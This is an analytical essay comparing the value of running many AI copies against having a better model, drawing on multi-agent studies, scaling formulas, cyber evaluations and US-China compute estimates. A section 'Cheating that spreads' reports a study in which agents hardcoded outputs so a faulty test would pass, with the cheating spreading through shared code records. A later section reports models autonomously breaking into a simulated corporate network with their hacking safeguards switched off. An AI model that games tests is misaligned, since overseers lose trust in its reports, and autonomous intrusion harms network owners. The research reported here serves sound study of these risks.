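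A checker that makes mistakes limits what repeated attempts can achieve. Suppose it accepts every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones. If 5% of attempts are correct (*p* = 5%), a thousand attempts produce about 50 correct answers and 950 wrong ones. The checker accepts all 50 and about 48 of the wrong ones, so only about half of the accepted answers are right. Another ten thousand attempts would not change that share. If the checker accepted only 0.1% of wrong answers, 98% of the accepted ones would be right. Software that verifies formal proofs accepts even fewer wrong answers. The only reliable way to check a plan to reorganise an industry, however, may be to carry it out.

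An operator can also use the extra tokens to let one copy reason for longer, which raises *p* instead of *n*. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues conclude that the best mix depends on the model's ability and the difficulty of the task. Their theory also reproduces an earlier experimental finding that accuracy rises with the logarithm of compute. Each doubling adds about the same number of percentage points, so going from 100 units of compute to 10,000 adds only about as much as going from one to 100.

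### Copies that make the same mistakes

Copies of one model have the same weights, so their attempts are not independent. Suppose a model succeeds 10% of the time on half of a set of problems and never on the rest, so that its average success rate is 5%. Ten attempts at each problem then solve 33% of the set, compared with the 40% that the formula gives for *p* = 5%. A hundred attempts solve 50%, compared with the formula's 99%, because the extra copies keep failing on the other half.

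Copies of a model can behave much alike. When Anthropic started 30 agents on the same project at the same moment, 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In another test, it asked a group of agents to each build something impressive, and more than half chose either a ray tracer (a program that draws realistic images) or a compiler that can compile itself. Although these agents could talk to one another, those with similar projects ran into similar failures.

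Where no checker exists, an operator might let the copies vote or average their judgments. Statisticians have a formula for how much information correlated opinions contain, which *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) applies to teams of agents. If *N* agents agree with one another to a degree *ρ* (zero for independent agents, one for identical ones), they are worth

*N* ÷ (1 + (*N* − 1) × *ρ*)

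independent agents. With *ρ* = 0.7, five agents are worth 1.3 and a million are worth 1.4.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.696 between the errors of agents running the same model in a simulated betting market. Markets of 5, 10, 20 and 40 such agents were right between 66.0% and 69.6% of the time, no better than one agent alone. The measured effective number of agents stayed between 1.41 and 1.48 at every size, and combining two different models, Llama and Qwen2.5, raised it to about 2.3. These were small models, and the correlation may fall as teams grow or as agents work from different information, which would let the effective number keep rising slowly. Even so, thousands of copies with the same evidence seem unlikely to add much to a single forecast.

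Adding different agents helps more than adding identical copies. In *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026) found across seven benchmarks that two agents with different models, prompts or tools could match or beat sixteen identical ones. Changing the prompt requires almost no extra resources, but the gain can be small. On school mathematics problems, giving sixteen voting agents different personas raised their accuracy from 89.7% to 92.1%. A country that ran its best model on every chip would have to create most of its diversity through prompts, or give some of the chips to weaker models.

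### Cheating that spreads

Copies can share faults and also pass them to one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them copies of OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade tricks aimed at the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task as specified. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by writing code that recognised the test's input and returned the expected answer.

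Of agents working alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 and 16 with a shared record of their teammates' latest code, in which an automatic check labelled each submission accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Catching cheats gave limited protection. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record also cheated.

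Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each network, and let each agent see the code of six neighbours. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Three rounds after the first exposure, 30% of agents were cheating where the honest agents that Vaid had planted stayed silent, and 12% where those agents posted warnings that the test was faulty.

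The set-up made it easy for cheating to spread, because no honest program could pass the test and agents that saw the cheat had code that could. But on a second problem, all 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule. Claude Opus 5.5 also resisted, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. So the 94% is not a rate for AI agents in general. Still, a country that runs one model on most of its chips gets that model's weakness, or its resistance, in every copy.

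The repeated-attempt formula applies to faults too. If each copy cheats 7% of the time when working alone and the copies act independently, the chance that at least one cheats is 77% for 20 copies and 99.9% for 100. A shared record can then spread the cheating to other copies. Keeping the copies apart would prevent this, but they would lose the shared notes that made each copy in *AgentFugue* more accurate.

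### Steps that have to wait

Some jobs contain steps that cannot start until others finish. Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl's work on parallel processors inspired, gives the greatest possible speed-up. If *q* is the share of the job that copies cannot split and *n* the number of copies, the job goes faster by a factor of

1 ÷ (*q* + (1 − *q*) ÷ *n*)

When 10% of a job cannot be split among copies, ten copies finish it 5.3 times as fast as one, and a hundred copies finish it 9.2 times as fast. Two hundred copies finish it only 9.6 times as fast, and no number of copies can finish it more than 10 times as fast.

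*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) tested Amdahl's law on teams of one to five agents. The agents wrote a mathematics library, analysed data and produced an image file. Each job had twenty subtasks, which the researchers assigned to agents in advance. Eighteen subtasks were independent in the most divisible version of a job, while sixteen depended on others in the least divisible version. With five agents, the law allows a speed-up of at most 3.6 times for the most divisible version and 1.2 times for the least divisible.

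The teams stayed within those bounds. The typical speed-up across team sizes was about 2.2 on the divisible jobs, while extra agents gave almost no speed-up on the serial ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed close to the theoretical limit on divisible work, while GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash fell well short of it. Five agents is far fewer than five million, but the law depends only on the structure of the job, so it should limit larger teams as well.

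One Ultrafast copy of GPT-6 Astra costs about the same as 48 standard copies, and which option finishes a job sooner depends on how much of the job is serial. If 10% is serial, the 48 copies give a speed-up of 8.4 and the fast copy gives 8, so they are about even. The fast copy is better if 20% is serial, because the speed-up from the 48 copies falls to 4.6, but worse if only 5% is serial, because theirs rises to 14.

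Amdahl's law limits how quickly copies can finish one job, but not how many jobs they can do. While one project waits for a serial step, the chips can run copies working on another, so a country with a hundred times as many copies could run a hundred such projects side by side. It wouldn't finish any of them sooner, though, which matters if the aim is to complete a particular project before a rival does.

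### Dividing one job among a team

Agents that work together also have to exchange information, and their messages use tokens that could have gone to the work. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of team across 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. They gave each team the same total step limit as a lone agent, so that any difference in performance came from how the agents divided the work.

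On financial analysis, teams with a coordinating agent raised the success rate from 35% to 63%, an improvement of 81%. One agent could study regulatory news while another read company filings and a third looked at operations. The coordinator then combined their findings.

On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than a single agent. The single agent succeeded 57% of the time, while teams whose agents worked without communicating succeeded 17% of the time. To craft a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, arranged the stones and made the wall. A team assigned separate agents to research the recipe and check the inventory, though neither job needed its own agent and only a third agent's work was necessary. Averaged over all the tasks tested, including those outside Minecraft, teams did about as well as single agents.

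Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to hurt performance once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks. The teams had no more steps than the lone agent, so the results show that splitting a fixed budget among more agents can waste a good part of it, not that more compute is useless. The teams needed 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as one agent to reach the same performance.

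In *More Capable, Less Cooperative* (2026), researchers added capacity by doubling a group from 10 to 20 agents and giving each agent the same number of rounds as before. Most models completed more tasks in total, but the score for how efficiently work moved through the group fell from 99.8% to 73.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 95.4% to 46.8% for OpenAI's o3-mini. In *MECoBench* (2026), teams of one to five agents working in simulated physical environments shared a fixed number of steps. Performance rose as the team grew, then levelled off and fell.

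Splitting work among several agents can also lose information that one agent would have kept in memory. Anthropic divided the facts relevant to a decision, such as whom to hire, among four agents so that the facts they all knew pointed to the wrong option. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups running other Claude models only 17% to 36% of the time.

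Newer models lose less work to coordination problems. Anthropic gave groups of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to build a fantasy game in shared code. As groups of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 grew, the share of their proposed changes that made it into the finished program fell steeply. At 80 agents, they proposed 876 and 980 changes, respectively, and few made it in. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview completed most of their changes, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents shared files and still completed most of their changes. The games were bad at every group size. Anthropic attributes this to the models' poor taste, which adding more copies would not fix.

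### Research on AI itself

Research combines several of these difficulties, and AI research adds another because its experiments run on the same kind of chips as the copies that design them. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that a lack of computing power for experiments holds the leading laboratories back more than a shortage of researchers does. It quotes a Google DeepMind researcher who guessed that his programme would go about five times faster with ten times the compute. A laboratory that wants to use AI models as researchers has to take chips from serving customers, training or experiments. The essay concludes that the laboratory should run none of these AI researchers if their ideas are no better than those of its best people.

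That is too strong, since a copy can also write code or reduce the compute an experiment needs, but there is still a trade-off. Suppose that ten times the experiment compute makes progress five times faster, as the DeepMind researcher guessed, and that ten times as many AI researchers would make it twice as fast. The best split is then to use 30% of a laboratory's research chips to run researchers and 70% for experiments. If the laboratory moves to 90% and 10%, it gets three times as many researchers, which multiplies the speed of progress by 1.4, but it loses six-sevenths of its experiments, which multiplies the speed by about 0.26. Overall, the speed of progress falls to roughly a third.

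If the laboratory instead doubled all its research chips and divided them in the same way, these assumptions imply that its progress would double. Adding only researchers helps a little, but adding chips helps more because they can also run experiments. The exponents are guesses, so the direction of this difference is more reliable than its size.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecast from the group behind *AI 2027*, includes the same bottleneck. As AI takes over more of the coding, further improvements in coding "matter less and less" because compute for experiments limits the project. The group now forecasts fully automated coding about three to five years later than its previous model did, mainly because it expects AI to speed up research less before that point. One of its forecasters thinks the model may still understate later progress, since a laboratory with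 abundant AI labour could turn to research that needs fewer experiments.

Forecasts of automated research also usually include a penalty for parallel effort. If the number of researchers grows by a factor of *k*, their effort is counted as growing by a factor of *k*^*λ*, where *λ* is less than one. The penalty accounts for duplicated work, coordination and time spent waiting for results. A common choice is *λ* = 0.5, which means a hundred times as many researchers provide ten times the effort. Some forecasters prefer 0.3 or less, and at 0.3 the same increase provides only about four times the effort. The table compares the square-root penalty with separable work and with a job that is 10% serial, all relative to one copy.

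| Copies | Separable work | 10% serial | Research effort, *λ* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 32 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 10 | 100 |

The penalty is larger than under Amdahl's law for small groups and much smaller for large ones, because it never caps the speedup. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, objects to the lack of a cap. He writes that no number of today's engineers with today's tools could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because someone has to identify an improvement, install it and test it, usually several times over. He argues that only so many researchers can work usefully at once, and that raising this limit requires better tools for dividing and combining their work. If those tools improve as fast as the number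 of AI researchers grows, the usual forecasts hold. If they improve more slowly, progress may still accelerate, but later or less sharply.

Trammell also sees reasons to expect a large one-time jump when AI takes over research. New copies start with everything their predecessors knew, without years of training, and can share code and experiment logs. Their main weakness at present is that they think alike. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects developers to be able to make copies more varied over time, perhaps more so than a human team.

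Nobody has measured the ceiling Trammell describes. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem for a fixed period, such as making the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficient. METR (2026) has used the same problem in work meant to find the budget at which people become more cost-effective than agents, which it calls the expenditure horizon. It estimated that people spend very roughly $2,500 of labour on each further 1% of improvement. The horizon exists only if agents' returns fall faster than people's as spending rises. In July 2026, METR's runs with agents were still preliminary.

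## How far a better model makes up for fewer copies

A country with fewer chips than its rival can try to close the gap with a better model, which finishes the same work with fewer tokens. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) reports that in April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 solved the same share with about 5 million. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only to about a third. If cost is roughly proportional to chip use, a country with GPT-5.2 could have matched, on this benchmark, a country with o4-mini and three times as many chips.

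### A formula for the exchange

Let *T* be the compute used to train a country's model, and *I* the compute the country uses to run it. Let *f*(*T*, *I*) be the country's output, meaning the number of tasks of a given kind that it finishes to a given standard. Epoch AI derives a formula for *f* from two assumptions.

One is that output grows in proportion to inference compute, because a country with twice as much can run twice as many copies:

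*f*(*T*, *I*) = *g*(*T*) × *I*

Here *g*(*T*) depends only on how much training the model had. The other assumption is that a country can swap one kind of compute for the other. If it divides its training compute by any factor *x*, it can keep the same output by multiplying its inference compute by *x*^*c*:

*f*(*T*, *I*) = *f*(*T* ÷ *x*, *I* × *x*^*c*)

The exponent *c* describes how much extra inference compute is needed to make up for less training compute. A model with a tenth of the training compute needs ten times the inference compute to do the same work if *c* = 1, and a hundred times if *c* = 2.

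Since the swap works for any *x*, let *x* equal *T*. Training compute then falls to 1, and the two assumptions together give

*f*(*T*, *I*) = *f*(1, *I* × *T*^*c*) = *g*(1) × *I* × *T*^*c*

Because *g*(1) is a fixed number, output is proportional to *I* × *T*^*c*.

The assumption about copies tends to overstate the benefit of having more of them. It roughly fits work that is easy to divide, such as searching code for flaws, but fits research badly because of the penalty for parallel effort. For work that is harder to divide, a better model is worth more than the formula implies.

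Suppose two countries start out equal, each with an output of 1. One acquires ten times as much inference compute, and its output rises to 10. The other trains its next model with ten times as much compute, and its output rises to 10^*c*. The comparison therefore depends almost entirely on *c*. At *c* = 1 the two countries produce the same amount. At *c* = 0.5 the country with the better model produces only about 3, and at *c* = 2 it produces 100. A tenfold increase in training compute is moderate by past standards, since each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about a hundredfold increase.

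### The evidence on the exchange rate

Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) proposes a rule of thumb that implies a value for *c*. It counts a factor of ten in inference compute as worth 0.7 of a factor of ten in pre-training, the stage of training in which a model learns to predict text. Making up for one factor of ten in pre-training therefore takes 1 ÷ 0.7 = 1.43 factors of ten in inference, so *c* is about 1.4. On that rule, the country with the better model beats the country with more chips by 27 to 10.

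Ord took 0.7 from a range of 0.5 to 1, which corresponds to values of *c* between 2 and 1. The better model could therefore have anything from a ten-to-one lead to no lead at all. His two sources are Andy Jones's 2021 study of board games and a 2023 survey of techniques by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson at Epoch AI. Both are older than the first reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* repeats the survey's warning that the tradeoff varies too much between techniques and subjects for any precise general figure.

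More recently, *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compared the best scores of models trained with different amounts of compute on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. To reach 70%, models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, while models trained with a tenth of that needed 1.6 million. That is about 14 times as many tokens, or 1.16 factors of ten. The paper gives the difference as 1.4 factors of ten, which would agree closely with Ord's rule but doesn't match its own token counts.

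Even 1.16 is probably too high, because it compares tokens rather than compute, and each token from a larger model takes more operations. Ord notes that under the usual recipe for pre-training, a developer with ten times the compute makes the model about three times larger and trains it on about three times as much text. Using fourteen times fewer tokens, each needing three times the compute, reduces total compute by a factor of only 4.5, so *c* would be about 0.7. Many developers now keep their models small and train them on more text. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had nine times as much training compute as the smaller gpt-oss-20b but uses only 1.4 times as many weights per token. That ratio gives a *c* of about 1.

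Reinforcement learning may have a much lower exchange rate than pre-training. In this later stage of training, the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and the developer adjusts the weights to make successful reasoning more likely. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* compares two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. A hundredfold increase in inference raised o1's score on a mathematics test from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, it takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match 100 times as much inference, so *c* is about 0.5. For pre-training, Ord equates a hundredfold increase with a thousandfold increase in inference, so *c* is about 1.5.

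Epoch AI calls this evidence thin. The charts contain few points, and the slope depends on the training method. In one comparison on smaller models, a newer algorithm improved scores more than twice as steeply as an older one. If developers have doubled the slope since o1, *c* for reinforcement learning would be about 1.

The table shows what each estimate implies for the country with ten times the training compute. Its rival, with ten times the inference compute, produces 10 in every row.

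| Basis | *c* | Output with the better model |
|---|---|---|
| Ord, reinforcement learning | 0.5 | 3 |
| Ruiloba Portilla's token counts, adjusted for model size | 0.7–1.0 | 5–10 |
| Epoch AI's rough central value | 1.0 | 10 |
| Ord's 0.7 rule | 1.43 | 27 |
| Ord, pre-training | 1.5 | 32 |
| The far end of the range behind Ord's rule | 2.0 | 100 |

The evidence behind these numbers is narrow or indirect. Jones varied training compute directly, but only for programs that play a board game. OpenAI's charts isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, but only on competition mathematics. In Ruiloba Portilla's comparison, models with more training also tend to be newer and to have better data, so some of the apparent effect of compute comes from other improvements. How developers divide their chips is also a small clue to the value of *c*. If output follows *I* × *T*^*c*, a developer with a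 fixed stock of chips maximises output by using a share *c* ÷ (1 + *c*) of them for training. That share is half at *c* = 1 and 59% at *c* = 1.43. OpenAI's split in 2025, about half for inference and half for research and training, fits a value near 1. But OpenAI was trying to earn revenue and prepare future models, not to maximise that year's output.

A value of around 1 seems the most reasonable guess, though 0.5 and 1.5 are both plausible. Across that range, ten times the training is worth about three to thirty times the copies.

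### Where the exchange stops

A very old model running on a vast number of chips would not match a modern one, and the formula fails well before that extreme. Epoch AI says the trade-off between training and inference compute usually holds over a few factors of ten. Ruiloba Portilla describes the combinations of the two that reach the same score as an L-shaped curve. Near the corner of the L, a developer can use less of one by using more of the other. Along either arm, adding more of one saves almost none of the other.

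One arm exists because a model eventually stops benefiting from more tokens. In every half-year of releases that Ruiloba Portilla examined, scores rose with the number of tokens and then levelled off. The models that used the most tokens often did not have the best scores. A model that does not know a fact, or cannot tell a good line of reasoning from a bad one, gains little from a longer attempt.

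This limit has risen as models have improved. Ord doubts that a GPT-4-level model could make good use of 100,000 times its normal inference, but OpenAI's o3 made use of 10,000 times as much inference as the company's smallest reasoning model, o1-mini. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, found the same pattern on hacking tasks. Old and new models both improved with larger token budgets, but the newer ones kept improving at budgets where the older ones had nearly stopped. Training therefore raises both what a country gets from each chip and how many chips it can usefully use on one problem.

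A better model can make up for fewer copies only up to a point, because every task takes some minimum of computation. A 500-word reply requires several hundred passes through the model, however well its developer trained it. Some tasks also have a ceiling on quality. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives the example of software that reads handwritten digits, which has been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s. A better model adds almost nothing there, so the country that can run more copies can read more digits.

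How far a better model makes up for fewer copies also depends on how hard the work is. Ruiloba Portilla compared how much gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b gained from extra tokens. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much per extra token as the smaller one. On tau2-bench, which tests agents on customer service, the smaller model gained more. In general the larger model's advantage was greatest on the harder tests, so a country running a weaker model on its chips might keep up in customer service but fall far behind in scientific software.

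### Tasks that weaker models cannot do

The formula implies that enough copies of any model can do any task, since *I* × *T*^*c* is never zero. The strongest argument for model quality is that some tasks are instead beyond a weaker model at any number of copies, while a better model might need only one copy.

In December 2026 AISI reported a result that looks like such a case. Its test network, Zero Energy, simulates a company's computer systems. According to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike earlier AISI networks, Zero Energy had no weak path deliberately planted for the models to find.

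AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models compromised the test network without human help in every completed run, 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and $168 of computing, and GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and $429. Both models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behavior AISI had not seen in its test networks before.

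The conditions favoured the attackers. AISI switched off the safeguards that stop the models from helping with hacking. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the simulation had no security team watching, and that a setup error gave the model a head start by granting it extra access. The test is therefore weak evidence of how the models would do against a real company. These conditions matter less for comparing the models if GPT-5.6 Sol had the same advantages and still failed.

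GPT-5.6 Sol may still have had some chance of success despite its failures. For example, a model with a 22% success rate would fail twelve attempts in a row about one time in twenty. If Sol's success rate were only 5%, at least one of a hundred copies would almost certainly succeed, and at the prices above, running them would cost a government very little.

Other tests suggest how a modest improvement in quality could produce such an abrupt change. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for security risks, found small differences between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on individual challenges. Sol succeeded 94% of the time at simulated network attacks and 85% of the time at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, while Astra succeeded 100% of the time at both. The two were almost equal at evading detection. But breaking into a whole network takes many steps in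 a row, and one of AISI's earlier test networks required 32. A model that succeeds at each step 85% of the time would complete all 32 in about one attempt in 180. At 94% per step, it would do so in 14% of attempts, and at 99%, in 72%.

Real attacks are more forgiving than this, because an agent can often retry a failed step. Still, on long chains of steps, a small gain in reliability can help as much as a hundredfold increase in copies. Extra copies also help less when someone is defending the network. In AISI's simulation a failed attempt only used up tokens, whereas a real security team might notice the first few failures and close the gap before the hundredth copy reached it.

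Two other results bear on whether more compute could have made up for Sol's weakness. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, an AISI study of seven models released up to February 2026, found no levelling off as token budgets grew. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, which is evidence that more compute can make up for a weaker model. But *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work*, a blog essay on AISI's tests, reports that in AISI's later work only the strongest models were still improving at 100 million tokens, while weaker ones, including the openly available Chinese model GLM-5.2, had stalled. If a country has only a stalled model, more chips will not get it past that point.

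The Zero Energy result is good evidence that a better model can do in one attempt what its predecessor could not do in a whole series. The country with the better model therefore needs very few chips to cross such a threshold. At $168 a run, its remaining chips determine only how many networks it can attack. However, Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra never succeeded against fully hardened targets.

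### How long a lead in quality lasts

A lead in model quality matters only while it lasts, and a rival has several ways to shorten it. The rival can close the gap at once by stealing the weights. Even without theft, an old model's advantage shrinks, because the cost of training a model to a given level has been falling about fourfold a year, according to an estimate Ord cites. For the same reason, a stolen model that nobody else could have matched in January saves the thief much less by December.

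Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. The rival can do this without the weights if it has enough of the better model's answers and reasoning to imitate. Epoch AI considers distillation one of the main reasons small, cheap models soon match the abilities of earlier large ones. It adds that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and do especially well on benchmarks, so the rival may have caught up by less than its scores suggest. Distillation probably also can't turn a model below a certain size into a capable general agent.

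A developer can also publish its weights, and then every country has them permanently. *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* cites an AISI estimate that the best open-weight models are four to seven months behind the leading closed ones at hacking. It also cites a finding by Anthropic that GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, builds complete exploits on one public benchmark about as often as Claude Mythos Preview. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to take over one of AISI's easier test networks.

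Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls five- to tenfold a year. At that rate, a country whose models are four to seven months behind would need about 1.7 to 3.8 times as much inference compute to do the same work, on tasks that its models can do at all. Part of the fall in cost comes from cheaper chips, which are available to both sides, so the true factor may be lower. But it could also be much higher. Ruiloba Portilla found that the cost of reaching a given score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, has been falling about 73-fold a year. At that pace, the same country would need about 4 to 12 times the compute.

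Once both countries have the same weights, *T* is equal for both and drops out of the comparison. A country with ten times the inference compute then produces ten times as much. The same thing happened with the ironclads Huntington describes.

### Better models made with inference

Inference chips also help improve model quality, because developers increasingly use inference in training. In reinforcement learning, a model must generate attempts before they can be scored, so much of the work is running copies of the model. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning added only about 1% to the training compute of the first reasoning models. For Grok 4, released in July 2025, xAI used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training.

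Ord does not think this can continue at the same pace. When reinforcement learning was a tiny share of total training compute, a developer could multiply it by ten and barely increase the total. For Grok 4, another tenfold increase would make the total 5.5 times larger. He also notes that Grok 4 does not seem to have improved much despite the extra compute. Still, a model is trained once but uses compute for long reasoning on every task, so a large increase in training compute can be worthwhile even if it saves only a little reasoning per task, provided the model will answer billions of requests.

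Developers can also use a model's long reasoning as training data for a new model that gives similar answers directly, and then repeat the process with the new model.

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go, is the clearest demonstration that this can work. Its network suggested promising moves, and a search program used the network thousands of times to look ahead, which made the system play much better. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves the search chose, and ran the search again with the improved network. Within 36 hours the system surpassed the version of AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol, and within 72 hours it beat that version 100 games to none. After 40 days and 29 million games against itself, the network without any search played at about the level of a human professional. With search, its rating was 5,185, against a little over 3,000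 for the best humans.

Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, which most work lacks. Ord wrote in October 2025 that no lab was known to have made the method work on language models. Ruiloba Portilla thinks the preconditions are now in place, because models are getting smaller and long reasoning is getting cheaper. He could not tell from public data whether any lab was using the method.

Automated research is a third way to turn inference compute into model quality. A laboratory can run copies of its model as researchers and engineers to develop a better next model, though limits on parallel effort and on compute for experiments still apply.

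Comparing ten times the inference with ten times the training is somewhat artificial, because a country with ten times as many chips of every kind can have both. Its output is 10 × 10^*c* times its rival's, which is 100 times at *c* = 1 and about 270 times at *c* = 1.43. Epoch AI calls this increasing returns to scale. Human workers do not provide these returns, because nobody can train one person and then run thousands of copies.

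### Whether a lead feeds on itself

Those who put quality first reply to both points that a better model is also a better researcher, so the country that has it improves its next model faster. By the time a rival has stolen, distilled or downloaded the current model, they argue, the leader has a better one and the gap has widened.

Epoch AI applies its formula to an economy in which AI makes the chips, no chip wears out and all output goes into more chips. Every doubling of the number of chips doubles the compute available for training, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^*c*. Growth therefore accelerates, and a country that starts slightly ahead keeps increasing its lead. Epoch AI says many of these assumptions are unrealistic, and the acceleration must stop once more training no longer improves the model at the tasks that matter.

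A lead can become more valuable without getting longer. If progress became twice as fast, so that costs fell 25- to 100-fold a year instead of 5- to 10-fold, a lead of four to seven months would be worth 3 to 15 times the inference compute, rather than 1.7 to 3.8 times. Pilz and colleagues add that even a small advantage may bring a disproportionate reward where models compete directly, as in financial trading.

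The leader can also make its best model harder to copy by keeping it for internal research. Rivals can't distill a model without its outputs, and an open release requires the developer's consent, so they would have to steal the model or develop their own. Ord warns that a company could substantially improve its leading model this way without anyone outside knowing.

Researchers disagree about whether the feedback is strong enough. Ord examined the mathematics of AI systems that speed up AI research and concluded that progress could become explosive under certain conditions. In a July 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, he said this probably will not happen, but he did not rule it out. Pilz and colleagues expect the leaders to keep their advantage for a different reason. Better algorithms and cheaper chips help everyone, but the developer with the most compute gets the best model out of them.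 If they are right, a lasting lead in model quality comes mostly from having more chips.

Comparing research speeds leads to the same conclusion. If *c* = 1 and a country trained its model with ten times its rival's compute but has only a tenth of the chips, both countries have the same effective number of AI researchers. But the country with the better model also has only a tenth as many chips for running experiments, and a better model does not replace those. If ten times the experiment compute makes progress five times faster, as the Google DeepMind researcher guessed, that country moves at a fifth of its rival's speed, and its lead shrinks.

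With equal chips, the lead widens instead. The better model provides ten times as many effective researchers, which is assumed above to double the speed of research. So a lead can compound, but only for a country with enough chips to use it. The exponents are guesses, and other guesses would give model quality more weight. If the exponents for researchers and experiments were swapped, the country with a tenth of the chips would just keep pace at *c* = 1.43.

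## What more copies give one country over another

In the spring of 2025, Lennart Heim, then a researcher at the think tank RAND, expected Chinese AI models to catch up with American ones within the year, but thought this would matter less than people in Washington feared. In RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), he argued that the United States would stay ahead because it had far more chips.

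Heim compares compute to factory equipment. A company with few production lines can still make one excellent product, but it can't make many units of it or try out many designs at once. Likewise, a country with few chips can train a very good model, since even American companies use only a fraction of their chips to train their best ones, but it can't run the model for everyone who would use it. Heim also compares AI systems to remote colleagues. A country with ten times as much compute can employ ten times as many of them, in fields from drug discovery to logistics.

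He made the same point in an earlier interview, ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, and added that a developer short of chips serves fewer users, so it earns less, collects less data and has less to spend on chips for its next model.

The chart in Heim's article shows the United States with 77% of total AI compute and China with 12%, a ratio of about 6.4 rather than ten. If both countries had equally good models and software and divided their chips between tasks in the same way, the United States could run a little over six times as many copies as China.

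A sixfold lead in AI workers would raise American output by a much smaller factor, because both countries also have human workers. The traffic estimate for spring 2026 put the world's AI providers at the equivalent of 6 million to 60 million workers in total. By Heim's shares, the United States would have 5 million to 46 million of them and China 0.7 million to 7 million. The upper figures would add about 27% to an American labour force of roughly 170 million, and 1% to a Chinese one of more than 700 million. If output grows with labour to the power 0.6, a common assumption in economics, a 27% larger workforce produces about 15% more. With the lower American figure, the gain is under 2%. American providers also serve many customers abroad, so part of this gain goes to other countries.

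Chinese models did not catch up in 2025. In *6 Graphs That Show Where the U.S. Leads China on AI* (January 2026), Ostrovsky reported that they lagged by an average of seven months. If costs fall as fast as Epoch AI estimates, a country seven months behind needs 2.6 to 3.8 times as much compute to do the same work. Multiplying that by Heim's 6.4 gives the United States 16 to 25 times as much finished work on tasks that both countries' models can do.

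### Compute in the two countries at the end of 2026

Later estimates of China's share are close to Heim's. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median, 660,000, is about a third of China's compute, which implies a total of around 2 million. Data centres worldwide were running 12 million to 16 million at the time, so China had roughly 13% to 17%. The *Europe 2031* project's compute forecast puts China's share at 11%, measured by the power its chips draw.

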